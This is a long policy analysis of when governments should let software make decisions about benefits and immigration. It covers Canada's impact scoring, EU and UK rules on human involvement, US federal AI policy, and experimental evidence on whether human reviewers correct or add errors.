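| Algorithm | Very few, because it follows simple rules that staff can explain | 3 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance and people's economic interests | 2 | 8 |
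| Impact | Full automation, a high impact on income and health, effects that last for months | 35 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information from several sources and other departments | 30 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 92 | 169 |

A raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum. That would put the system at Level III, where an official would have to make every final decision.

The department then gets 7 points out of 10 for consulting people and 57 out of 67 for its other precautions. Its mitigation score is therefore 64 out of 77, or 83%, so it can deduct 15% from the raw score. That leaves 78.2 points, which is 46% of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, so it can stop people's rent money by itself. If the department had scored 61 for mitigation instead of 64, it would have needed an official for every case.

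This would be easier to defend if the precautions made wrongful suspensions much less likely, but many don't. Departments get credit for steps such as completing a privacy assessment and recording which version of the software made each decision. These are worth doing, but they won't prevent a wrongful suspension when a tenant lost her job in March and her tax record still shows last year's salary.

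The weighting is also odd, because the data area carries more points than the impact area, which covers what the decision does to people. A system could get the maximum score for both the decision and its impact, 60 points, and still reach only 36%, well inside Level II. A dangerous system will usually score points in other areas too, but a harsh decision made by simple software using little data could get a surprisingly low rating. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the rating.

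Discretion rules out full automation under section 35a, but in Canada it only adds a few points to a system's score. Public Services and Procurement Canada, for example, was building an assistant for staff who deal with pay problems. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, completed on an earlier version of the questionnaire, shows the points for each answer. The system got four points because it would make assessments requiring judgement, and three because the project was under intense public scrutiny.

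A department can involve people more than a system's impact level requires, as it did with the study permit software. Immigration News Canada reports that the software had a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. The deduction lowers the impact score to 49.3 points, or 29%, which is Level II. The Directive's earlier text would have let the software decide alone at that level, but the department left the final decision to its officers.

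The Canadian assessment is a good way to decide how much review, training and senior approval a system needs. It is much less convincing for deciding whether an official is needed at all, because a few points for paperwork can change the answer. An agency that adopted it could add a rule that no score can override, such as requiring an official whenever a decision would stop the money someone lives on.

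### Automating approvals only

Many agencies automate only decisions that favour the person affected, as most agencies in New Zealand's 2018 survey did. Software approves straightforward cases and sends the rest to an official, who decides whether to refuse them.

The main argument for automating approvals but not refusals is that a department has the staff and legal powers to recover a rent supplement it wrongly granted, but a tenant it wrongly refuses may be in arrears before anyone corrects the decision.

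Approvals are also easier to automate safely. The software doesn't have to recognise every valid claim, as long as it is right about the ones it grants. If it can't determine whether a missed bus is a good reason, it can refer the claim to a person who can.

Finnish law also treats approvals differently. Normally an authority can automate a decision about a person only if she can ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision in full. This condition doesn't apply if the decision grants her request and doesn't concern anyone else.

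Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses the approach widely. Most of the decision-making tools in its *Uses of technology across the department* approve only eligibility, meaning that a routine applicant meets the programme's requirements. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, which includes checking for crime and security concerns, and makes the final decision. Two tools, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for emergency travel from Ukraine, can give final approval in some cases. If software doesn't approve someone's eligibility for a work permit extension, an officer may still do so, according to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*.

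An approvals-only rule would settle the two managers' disagreement about the Jobseeker claim. Software could restart the payments if the claimant met every criterion and the criteria were purely factual. An official would look at all other claims.

The rule can still seriously disadvantage applicants whom the software doesn't approve. Their applications join a queue, and a long enough wait can amount to a refusal. Study permit extensions were taking an average of 162 days when IRCC published details of its tool. If a programme has a limited number of places, quick approvals could also fill them before officers reach the remaining files. So a policy should set a time limit for the cases that software passes to officers, and the agency needs enough staff to meet it.

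Officers may also be more suspicious of an application if they know that software didn't approve it. IRCC withholds the system's rules and analysis from officers, but it does so to stop them from trusting the software's approvals too readily. An officer who has to assess someone's eligibility from scratch can presumably guess that the software didn't approve it.

Software that never refuses anyone can still treat groups unequally. Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, all eligible. The software approves 900 people in Group A but only 600 in Group B, perhaps because Group B's records have more gaps. Officers examine the rest and wrongly refuse 5% of them, which is 5 people in Group A and 20 in Group B, even though the officers treated both groups alike.

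Both groups might still be better off than before. If officers had examined everyone and made mistakes at the same rate, they would have wrongly refused 50 people in each group. But officers now get the difficult files, so their error rate will probably rise. If it went above 12.5% for Group B, that group would have more wrongful refusals than without the software.

The Canadian questionnaire asks whether the system performs differently for different groups, whether any difference is justified, and what would happen to someone the system wrongly overlooked.

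Approvals-only rules also tend to be written for applications, but many adverse decisions start with a missed deadline, as New Zealand's automated suspensions did. An agency could truthfully say that its software never refuses an application while the same software stops payments to people who haven't replied to a letter.

Some benefits also end automatically unless the agency renews them. Software that can only renew benefits never makes an adverse decision, but anyone whose benefit it doesn't renew loses the money unless an official renews it in time. A policy should therefore define adverse decisions by their effect. The safeguards for adverse decisions should apply if a person would end up with less because of what the software did, or because nobody acted on a case it left undecided.

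Approvals can do harm as well. Granting $200 a week to someone who is entitled to $260 is partly a refusal, and granting too much can leave them with a debt. An approval can also hurt someone else, such as when one parent's successful claim reduces what the other receives. An automated decision should count as favourable only if it grants the whole claim and nobody else loses by it.

Automating some refusals can also be reasonable. If a pension starts at 65 and the applicant is 40, an official has no judgment to make, and a quick answer lets her look for other help sooner. Finland allows refusals like this as long as a person reconsiders them on request. Some Finnish authorities are more cautious than the law requires. Finnish Customs, for example, doesn't automate sanctions against its customers. An agency could sensibly allow automated refusals that depend on a single fact if it first asks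 the applicant to confirm that fact.

### Comparing software with officials

An approvals-only rule leaves refusals to officials, which isn't always safer, because officials get tired, disagree with each other and keep people waiting. An alternative is to automate any decision, favourable or not, if the software would outperform the existing human process. Supporters of this approach can fairly point out that banning automated refusals doesn't help the people whom officials wrongly refuse.

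Canada's questionnaire asks how well a programme currently performs against its targets, how the system would change that, and whether the department has considered alternatives without automation. But a department could answer in terms of processing times without finding out how often its officials are wrong. The pay assistant's assessment, for example, reported that agents were spending 22% less time on each case on average. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether more people got the right pay.

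A proper comparison requires knowing the right answers. To establish them, an agency could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of past cases again without seeing the original outcomes. Comparing the software with the original decisions wouldn't be enough, because software that copied every mistake officials had made would get a perfect score. IRCC plans to check its study permit tool against human decisions. This check should expose strange results, but it mostly measures agreement.

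It would help to have two people decide each sampled case separately. If they nearly always agreed, the agency would have evidence of the settled practice that is relevant under Finnish law. If they often disagreed, the decision would probably call for discretion, and the agency would have no agreed answers to check the software against.

An agency should count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are valid. Officials wrongly refuse 30 people and wrongly approve 30, while software wrongly refuses 45 and wrongly approves 5. The software is more accurate, with 50 mistakes to the officials' 60, but it wrongly refuses 50% more people. Before automating refusals, an agency should have to show that wrongful refusals would fall, both overall and within each main group of applicants.

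The comparison also has to cover the whole process. Testing the software's calculations would not have revealed the unread forms behind many of New Zealand's 2026 suspensions. The agency should consider what officials could do with the money it would spend on software, since a few more staff might clear the backlog.

An average error rate can hide a large failure, because software repeats an error for everyone until somebody notices. An agency therefore needs to estimate how bad a single fault could get before anyone stopped it, as well as how many mistakes to expect in a normal month. But one correction fixes the software for every later case, while retraining hundreds of officials is slow and unreliable.

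A good result can go out of date. IRCC excluded data from before 2024 when it trained the study permit model, because the student programme had changed so much in December 2023 and January 2024. A comparison from before those changes would have been a poor guide to how the software would perform after them.

Few agencies are likely to have evidence this good when they first propose a system, so allowing automation only for favourable outcomes is the better starting point. A team that wanted to automate a refusal could ask for an exception and use the comparison to justify it. The proposal would still have to pass the tests on law and discretion. Greater accuracy doesn't give an agency legal authority that Parliament has withheld, and a tenant who loses her rent supplement has a right to know why, even if the software rarely makes mistakes.

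## What counts as human involvement

Having an official review rent supplement suspensions helps tenants only if the official can catch a wrong one. Suppose a tenant lost her job in March, but her tax record still shows last year's salary. The officer reviewing her case sees her name, the words "income above limit" and a button marked "confirm", which he clicks. The agency can truthfully record that a person made the decision, but the tenant loses the money just as she would have without the review.

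A policy has to set out what an official must be able to do, and must actually do, before a decision counts as his. The UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, suggested that an official could lawfully rely on automated output if he can show that he exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

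Lectures and reports are not binding, and staff could interpret "meaningful" human involvement in many ways. An agency can make the term usable by specifying the working conditions it requires: authority, information, training, time and a written record.

### Working conditions for a real decision

The officer needs the authority to reject the software's output, and rejecting it shouldn't be harder than accepting it. If he needs a manager's approval to keep paying the tenant but not to stop her payments, he will be tempted to stop them. A daily target for closed cases has a similar effect, because phoning the tenant takes longer than clicking "confirm".

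The official also needs a way to question the rule itself. When staff at New Zealand's welfare ministry questioned the loss of pensioners' winter payments, the ministry defended the system for three months because the system was applying the Act as written. Authority to change individual decisions would not have let staff fix the Act. A policy should say who must answer such questions, and how quickly.

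The caseworker's screen should show the evidence as well as the result: the tenant's tax record, the year it covers, anything she has sent in and the reason the software flagged her. Sales suggests that courts should check whether the official considered how relevant the system's inputs were, how accurate it is in live use, what it left out and how uncertain its predictions are. That is a lot to ask of a caseworker with a full queue, so the agency could put the system's accuracy and known weaknesses on a single page, letting him concentrate on information about the tenant that the software doesn't have.

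Training has to cover both the benefit and the software. An officer who knows the benefit rules may not realise that the tax data is a year old, and a general course on responsible AI wouldn't tell them. A data analyst may know how old the data is but not that the tenant could qualify on other grounds. The US government's main policy on federal AI, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires periodic, system-specific training for staff who operate high-impact AI.

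The reviewer needs enough time to read the tenant's file and to contact the tenant if something looks wrong. The agency should time experienced staff doing this on real cases and set caseloads accordingly.

Finally, the officer should write down his own reasons before the decision takes effect. Sales notes that courts strongly resist new reasons that officials supply afterwards. A tick next to "I have reviewed this case" proves very little, while a sentence such as "her employer confirmed on 3 June that she still works there" is much better evidence because he could not honestly have written it without checking. If software drafts the reasons and he only approves them, the record is no evidence of his thinking.

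Many agencies would naturally ask for reasons only when an official departs from the software's recommendation. That makes agreeing quicker, so a policy should require reasons either way, at least for adverse decisions.

These conditions give the officer a chance to correct the software. Researchers have run experiments to test whether officials take that chance.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

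In European data protection law, the extent of human involvement determines whether special protections apply. Article 22 of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government agency would usually need such a law to make these decisions without human involvement.

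Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She then asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her her score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

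The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not have the details needed to explain it.

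The judgment should worry any agency whose officials nearly always follow a score. But it set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and part of its reasoning depended on two separate companies being involved, so it applies most clearly to an agency that gets scores from a contractor or another department. An agency that scores its own applicants can look up how it did so, and it might argue that the same gap in protection doesn't arise.

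Frequent agreement doesn't prove that officials aren't thinking, because the software may usually be right. An agency whose officials frequently agree with the software would need to show that they examined the cases, which is a good reason to keep a written record.

### The UK's new test

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, reliability or behaviour.

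The old article prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new articles allow most such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the agency must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

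The officer with the "confirm" button would probably fail this test, since he had no evidence in front of him and considered nothing. He would probably pass under the same Act's rules for the intelligence services, because the button let him accept the decision. Those rules treat a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An agency writing its own definition should therefore require the official to consider the case, not just have the chance to.

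The definition of "meaningful" human involvement could also change. The Secretary of State can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that particular cases do or do not meet the standard. A minister could use this power to decide whether hurried sign-offs count. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation about updated guidance on 31 March 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

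### The duty to make inquiries

English public law also has an older test, from the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), a dispute about schools. The test applies whether or not an agency uses software.

Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a council that wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. He could do so only if he was satisfied that the new council was acting unreasonably, and he objected partly to how it would choose pupils for 240 places. Teaching unions had threatened not to cooperate with the selection. Nothing indicated that he had considered whether head teachers would keep refusing if he let the council proceed.

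The minister lost the case. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" to answer it.

The right question in the tenant's case is whether she earns too much now, but the officer asked only whether the software had flagged her. Reasonable steps would include checking the date of the tax record and contacting her if it was old. A court probably wouldn't expect a phone call in every case, but the duty may be heavier when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the duty is heavier for some decisions to detain migrants.

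An agency can't escape this duty by having an official sign the decision, because the court examines the inquiry itself. But the court can do so only if someone sues, and a tenant in arrears is unlikely to. A policy can apply the same test before any lawsuit by stating, for each type of decision, the question the official must answer and the minimum checks they must make.

### What agencies gain from nominal review

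If a rule covers only fully automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by adding an official at the end of the process. Careful review by that official would protect the person affected, but hurried review costs the agency much less. Because the paperwork looks the same in both cases, only an investigation would reveal which kind of review took place.

The Standard used by New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development requires a person to be involved if too much bias remains in an automated process. The ministry acknowledges that the decision then no longer counts as automated. The Standard's duties to explain the automation and monitor the process therefore stop applying to a system the ministry already knows is biased, unless the ministry chooses to keep them.

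The UK's reform may have somewhat weakened agencies' incentive to overstate human involvement, because they can now usually make solely automated decisions. But an agency still avoids the safeguards for those decisions if it can call the official's part meaningful.

Canada removes most of the incentive by covering assisted decisions too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide to the Directive's scope gives as examples a score, a recommendation to approve or refuse, a summary of the applicant's information, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The system's impact level still affects how much the official has to do.

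Canada's Directive does not cover software that applies straightforward legal criteria without replacing anyone's judgement, even if no person is involved. The guide's example is a minimum age of 18, which seems a reasonable exemption. But a department might be tempted to describe stopping a benefit after a missed deadline in the same way, and New Zealand's suspensions showed how much harm such a simple rule can do.

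### The dispute over Homeland Security

The US policy, M-25-21, is also meant to stop agencies from avoiding safeguards by involving an official. It sets minimum safeguards for *high-impact AI*, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

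The policy is narrower than Canada's in two ways. It excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover New Zealand's suspension system. The phrase "a principal basis" also lets an agency argue that its official relied mainly on something else. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, but an official can decide in writing that a particular use isn't. The agency must then publish a summary of the decision and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

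The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) appears to have used this option heavily in the list of AI uses it published in January 2026, according to the trade publication FedScoop. The department still classified 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

Two tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) show how the department distinguishes high-impact tools from others. DHS's entry for *Mobile Fortify*, an app that helps agents confirm people's identities in the field, classifies it as high-impact. The department's entry for *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), which extracts addresses from documents such as warrants so that officers can build leads more quickly, does not classify it as high-impact.

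A mistake in extracting an address could send officers to the wrong home, even though the task seems clerical. An officer who compares the address with the warrant could notice the mistake, but much of the time saved presumably comes from reading the documents less closely.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that DHS avoids the safeguards by claiming that a person always reviews the software's output. She thinks this defense fails because people can't judge independently once they have seen that output. She also writes that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, but this is overstated because DHS has classified one of them, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact.

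Froude's example of the border surveillance towers is stronger. The towers detect people, vehicles and animals, and alert border agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS argues that the system only signals that something it has learned to recognise is there. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different decisions. An agent still decides whether to detain someone, but he went to the spot because of the alert. M-25-21 covers "decisions or actions", so Froude's reading is better if being stopped by armed agents is a significant effect, as it surely is for a migrant.

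Before the current policy, DHS listed tools for translating and extracting information from emails and phones as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output, Just Security reported. A stated reason like this can at least be challenged. According to FedScoop, Customs and Border Protection gave no justification when it withdrew the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers in an update to DHS's newer list.

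An agency could avoid much of this dispute by applying the same basic safeguards to automated and assisted decisions. Where it still needs to distinguish between them, it should have someone outside the team that runs the system assess what would have happened without the software's output.

### How long a real review takes

New Zealand's welfare ministry grants the Winter Energy Payment automatically. In a rare published estimate of the staff needed to replace software, the ministry calculated in its 2025 impact statement that granting the payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. With 900,000 recipients, each staff member would handle 1,500 cases, or about 37 a day over 40 working days.

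In a working day of seven and a half hours, this allows 12 minutes per case, assuming no breaks or meetings. The table shows how many staff the same 900,000 cases would need at other speeds.

| Minutes per case | Cases per person per day | Staff needed for eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 |
| 5 | 90 | 250 |
| 12 | 37.5 | 600 |
| 30 | 15 | 1,500 |

The ministry's figure is only a rough guide. The ministry used it to argue for keeping automation, and it estimates the cost of the work involved in granting payments, not in checking a system's recommendations.

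Twelve minutes is probably enough for a winter payment, where the official mainly has to confirm that someone receives a qualifying benefit. It would be tight for the tenant's case, because the officer could read a short file, notice the old tax record and write two sentences, but he couldn't also phone her, wait for a payslip and read it. With one minute per case, he could do little more than click "confirm".

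An agency that would need 1,500 staff for half-hour reviews would need only 50 for one-minute reviews, and it could describe the decisions as human in either case. If a policy requires an official but doesn't set a caseload, whoever controls the budget can decide how long reviews take.

However, officials rarely need to review every case, and having them approve 900,000 routine payments would achieve little. In 2026, the ministry unintentionally stopped winter payments to 16,270 people. About 27 staff could have spent half an hour on each of these cases over eight weeks, if the cases had arrived evenly. Those staff would also have needed a way to question the Act, which was the source of the error.

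### When there aren't enough staff

Some officials think even limited review is becoming unaffordable. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in a conference speech that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted software to do the work and report back.

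Rojas instead proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and a minimal role, isolating them within the department's networks and monitoring them continuously. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a strong risk management framework. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models, whose output it believes it can trust, and monitors them continuously.

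These are sensible precautions for the network tools Rojas seems to have had in mind, because they limit the damage if software does something it shouldn't. They do much less for the tenant, since the software that stopped her rent money was allowed to read the record and stop the payment. Monitoring might eventually reveal a pattern of such mistakes, but only after many tenants had lost money.

Minimal privileges would help her if the agency limited the outcomes the software could bring about on its own. The software could continue payments and flag doubtful cases, but a suspension would take effect only after an official had considered it. If the agency ran short of staff, tenants would still be paid while their cases waited. This would cost the agency money, and some tenants would build up debts to it, so the agency would need to limit how much it later recovered from them.

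An agency that lacks the resources to do this should classify the suspensions as automated and check them against its rules for automated decisions. Those rules may forbid them. If they don't, the agency should at least tell the tenant that no official has looked at her case, so that she knows to ask for a human review.

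## Whether human review corrects errors

Most of the rules described so far are based on the assumption that an official with enough time, authority and information will correct the software's mistakes and leave its correct results alone. Researchers have tested this assumption repeatedly and found that people often miss mistakes they could have caught, and that they also overturn correct results.

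### Green's survey of oversight policies

At the University of Michigan, Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world. They included laws, bills, official guidance, and material on two controversial kinds of risk score. He found three approaches:

- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
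- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Green puts Canada's Directive in this group, along with Stats NZ reports from 2018 and 2020.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these policies reliably protects people. Agencies can avoid restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by having a person nominally sign off on them. Laws with these restrictions often let people request human review after a decision, but that only helps those who know about the right and are able to wait.

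Relying on discretion assumes that officials use it well. Green cites research in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them.

For their involvement to be "meaningful", officials must understand the software and weigh its output against everything else they know. But in several studies Green reviews, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

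Green thinks the problem with human review is the task itself. An agency usually adopts software because it predicts something better than staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision.

He also argues that weak oversight is itself harmful, because it makes bad software look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", although he had already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

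Green wants agencies to produce evidence before they rely on reviewers. Before using software in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to show that the software suits the decision, that people can oversee it, and that decisions improve as a result. The agency would test the arrangement on ordinary volunteers and then on the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could put the software into use. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

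None of the policies he surveyed required tests like these, and it's hard to think of a good reason to leave them out. The case for public approval is less clear, because a council can approve a bad system, and a welfare ministry probably changes its software far more often than a city buys cameras.

Green's pessimism about reviewers is also a little too broad. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer cannot check at the time. Other decisions depend on facts that a reviewer can check. For example, an officer who doubts a tenant's tax record can ask the tenant for a payslip.

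### Advice that suits the reviewer

Human review can also go wrong in ways other than automation bias. In two early experiments, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

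Researchers use the term *selective adherence* for people's tendency to follow advice when it fits what they already believe. Officials might behave differently, especially if a scandal has made them alert to discrimination.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

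About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who used the generic system were just as likely to follow it as those who used the fair system were to follow theirs. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians.

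The professionals in this experiment often disagreed with the software, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the bias still affected their choices, so an agency can't cite frequent disagreement as proof that its officials are filtering out bias.

The generic system was the more accurate of the two, at about 92% against 85%. Most participants would have earned more by following whichever system they had, which makes the result harder to interpret. But officials with targets to meet face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

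Reviewers can also bring in considerations that the law excludes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant swayed the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different experiment in which sympathy did not sway the judges, although they again paid little attention to the law.

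No judge in either experiment reviewed a model's output, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about whether human review corrects errors. But if software has correctly applied a rule that leaves no discretion, a reviewer who weighs factors outside the rule will sometimes replace a lawful result with an unlawful one.

### Right and wrong suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent experiment to everyday benefits work, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance and deliberately made up to 21 of them wrong, so they knew how accurate each person's chatbot was.

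| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right. Seeing the wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds, so caseworkers were giving up answers they would probably have got right alone.

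Caseworkers also couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it was.

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite mistake. Anyone who copied every suggestion from one of those chatbots would have scored at least 96%, but the caseworkers averaged 76% because they rejected many correct suggestions. The chatbots still improved the caseworkers' answers, so an agency that only compared assisted staff with unaided staff would miss that the assisted staff were less accurate than the chatbots.

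These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. They also cover many programmes, and Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. Government officers who specialise in one benefit would probably catch more mistakes. On the other hand, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted on the job too.

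### How review can add errors

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Officials review every case and fix 30 of the mistakes, which leaves 70. They also overturn 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which creates 45 new mistakes. The total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 115.

When there are nine correct results for every wrong one, reviewers who leave 95% of the correct results alone can still introduce more errors than they fix.

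The general condition needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the software's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. Out of *N* cases:

- The software makes *eN* mistakes.
- Reviewers remove *ceN* of them.
- Reviewers add *f*(1 − *e*)*N* new ones.

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

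If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one. In the example, they change 30% of wrong results and 5% of correct ones, which makes them only six times as likely. The next table gives the share of mistakes that reviewers would have to catch to fix as many errors as they introduce.

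| How often the software is wrong | If reviewers overturn 1% of correct results | If reviewers overturn 5% of correct results |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% | 45% |
| 5% | 19% | 95% |
| 2% | 49% | Impossible |
| 1% | 99% | Impossible |

This condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves, so reviewers who reduced errors in the first year could be adding errors by the third without having changed how they work.

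Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. In the example, reviewers changed 75 results and only 30 of those changes (40%) were right, so review did not reduce errors.

The *override rate*, the share of results that officials reject or change, is 7.5% here. By itself, it is very little evidence of whether review corrects errors. If 60 of the 75 changes had been right, the rate would have been the same, but total errors would have fallen to 55.

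This arithmetic assumes that each case has two possible outcomes, such as paying or suspending. If the decision is an amount of money, a reviewer can also replace one wrong figure with another.

It also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 cases are all proposed suspensions of a rent supplement. Reviewers correctly keep the supplement in place for 30 tenants who are entitled to it and wrongly keep it in place for 45 who aren't. If wrongly stopping the supplement is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying it, the review was worthwhile even though the total number of errors rose.

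That defence depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes continue payments or stop them. If reviewers could also stop payments that the software would have continued, some of the errors they introduced would be wrongful suspensions, just as American judges detained people whom a risk score had recommended releasing. An agency can prevent this by letting reviewers cancel an adverse decision but not make one, much as New Zealand's welfare law does.

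### Where people improved the outcome

Green acknowledges one exception to his argument. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous risk scores. It also cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too heavily on software, and that having to answer to others makes them less prone to automation bias.

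A later randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, also in child protection, provides stronger evidence. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and who investigate roughly 30% of them. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

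Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Differences in harm between racial and income groups also roughly halved, but those estimates weren't statistically significant.

The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them some searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

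It probably helped that the social workers had information the software lacked, knew what data the score was based on, discussed each case as a group, and were free to ignore the score. An officer who works alone and sees only the software's result has none of these advantages.

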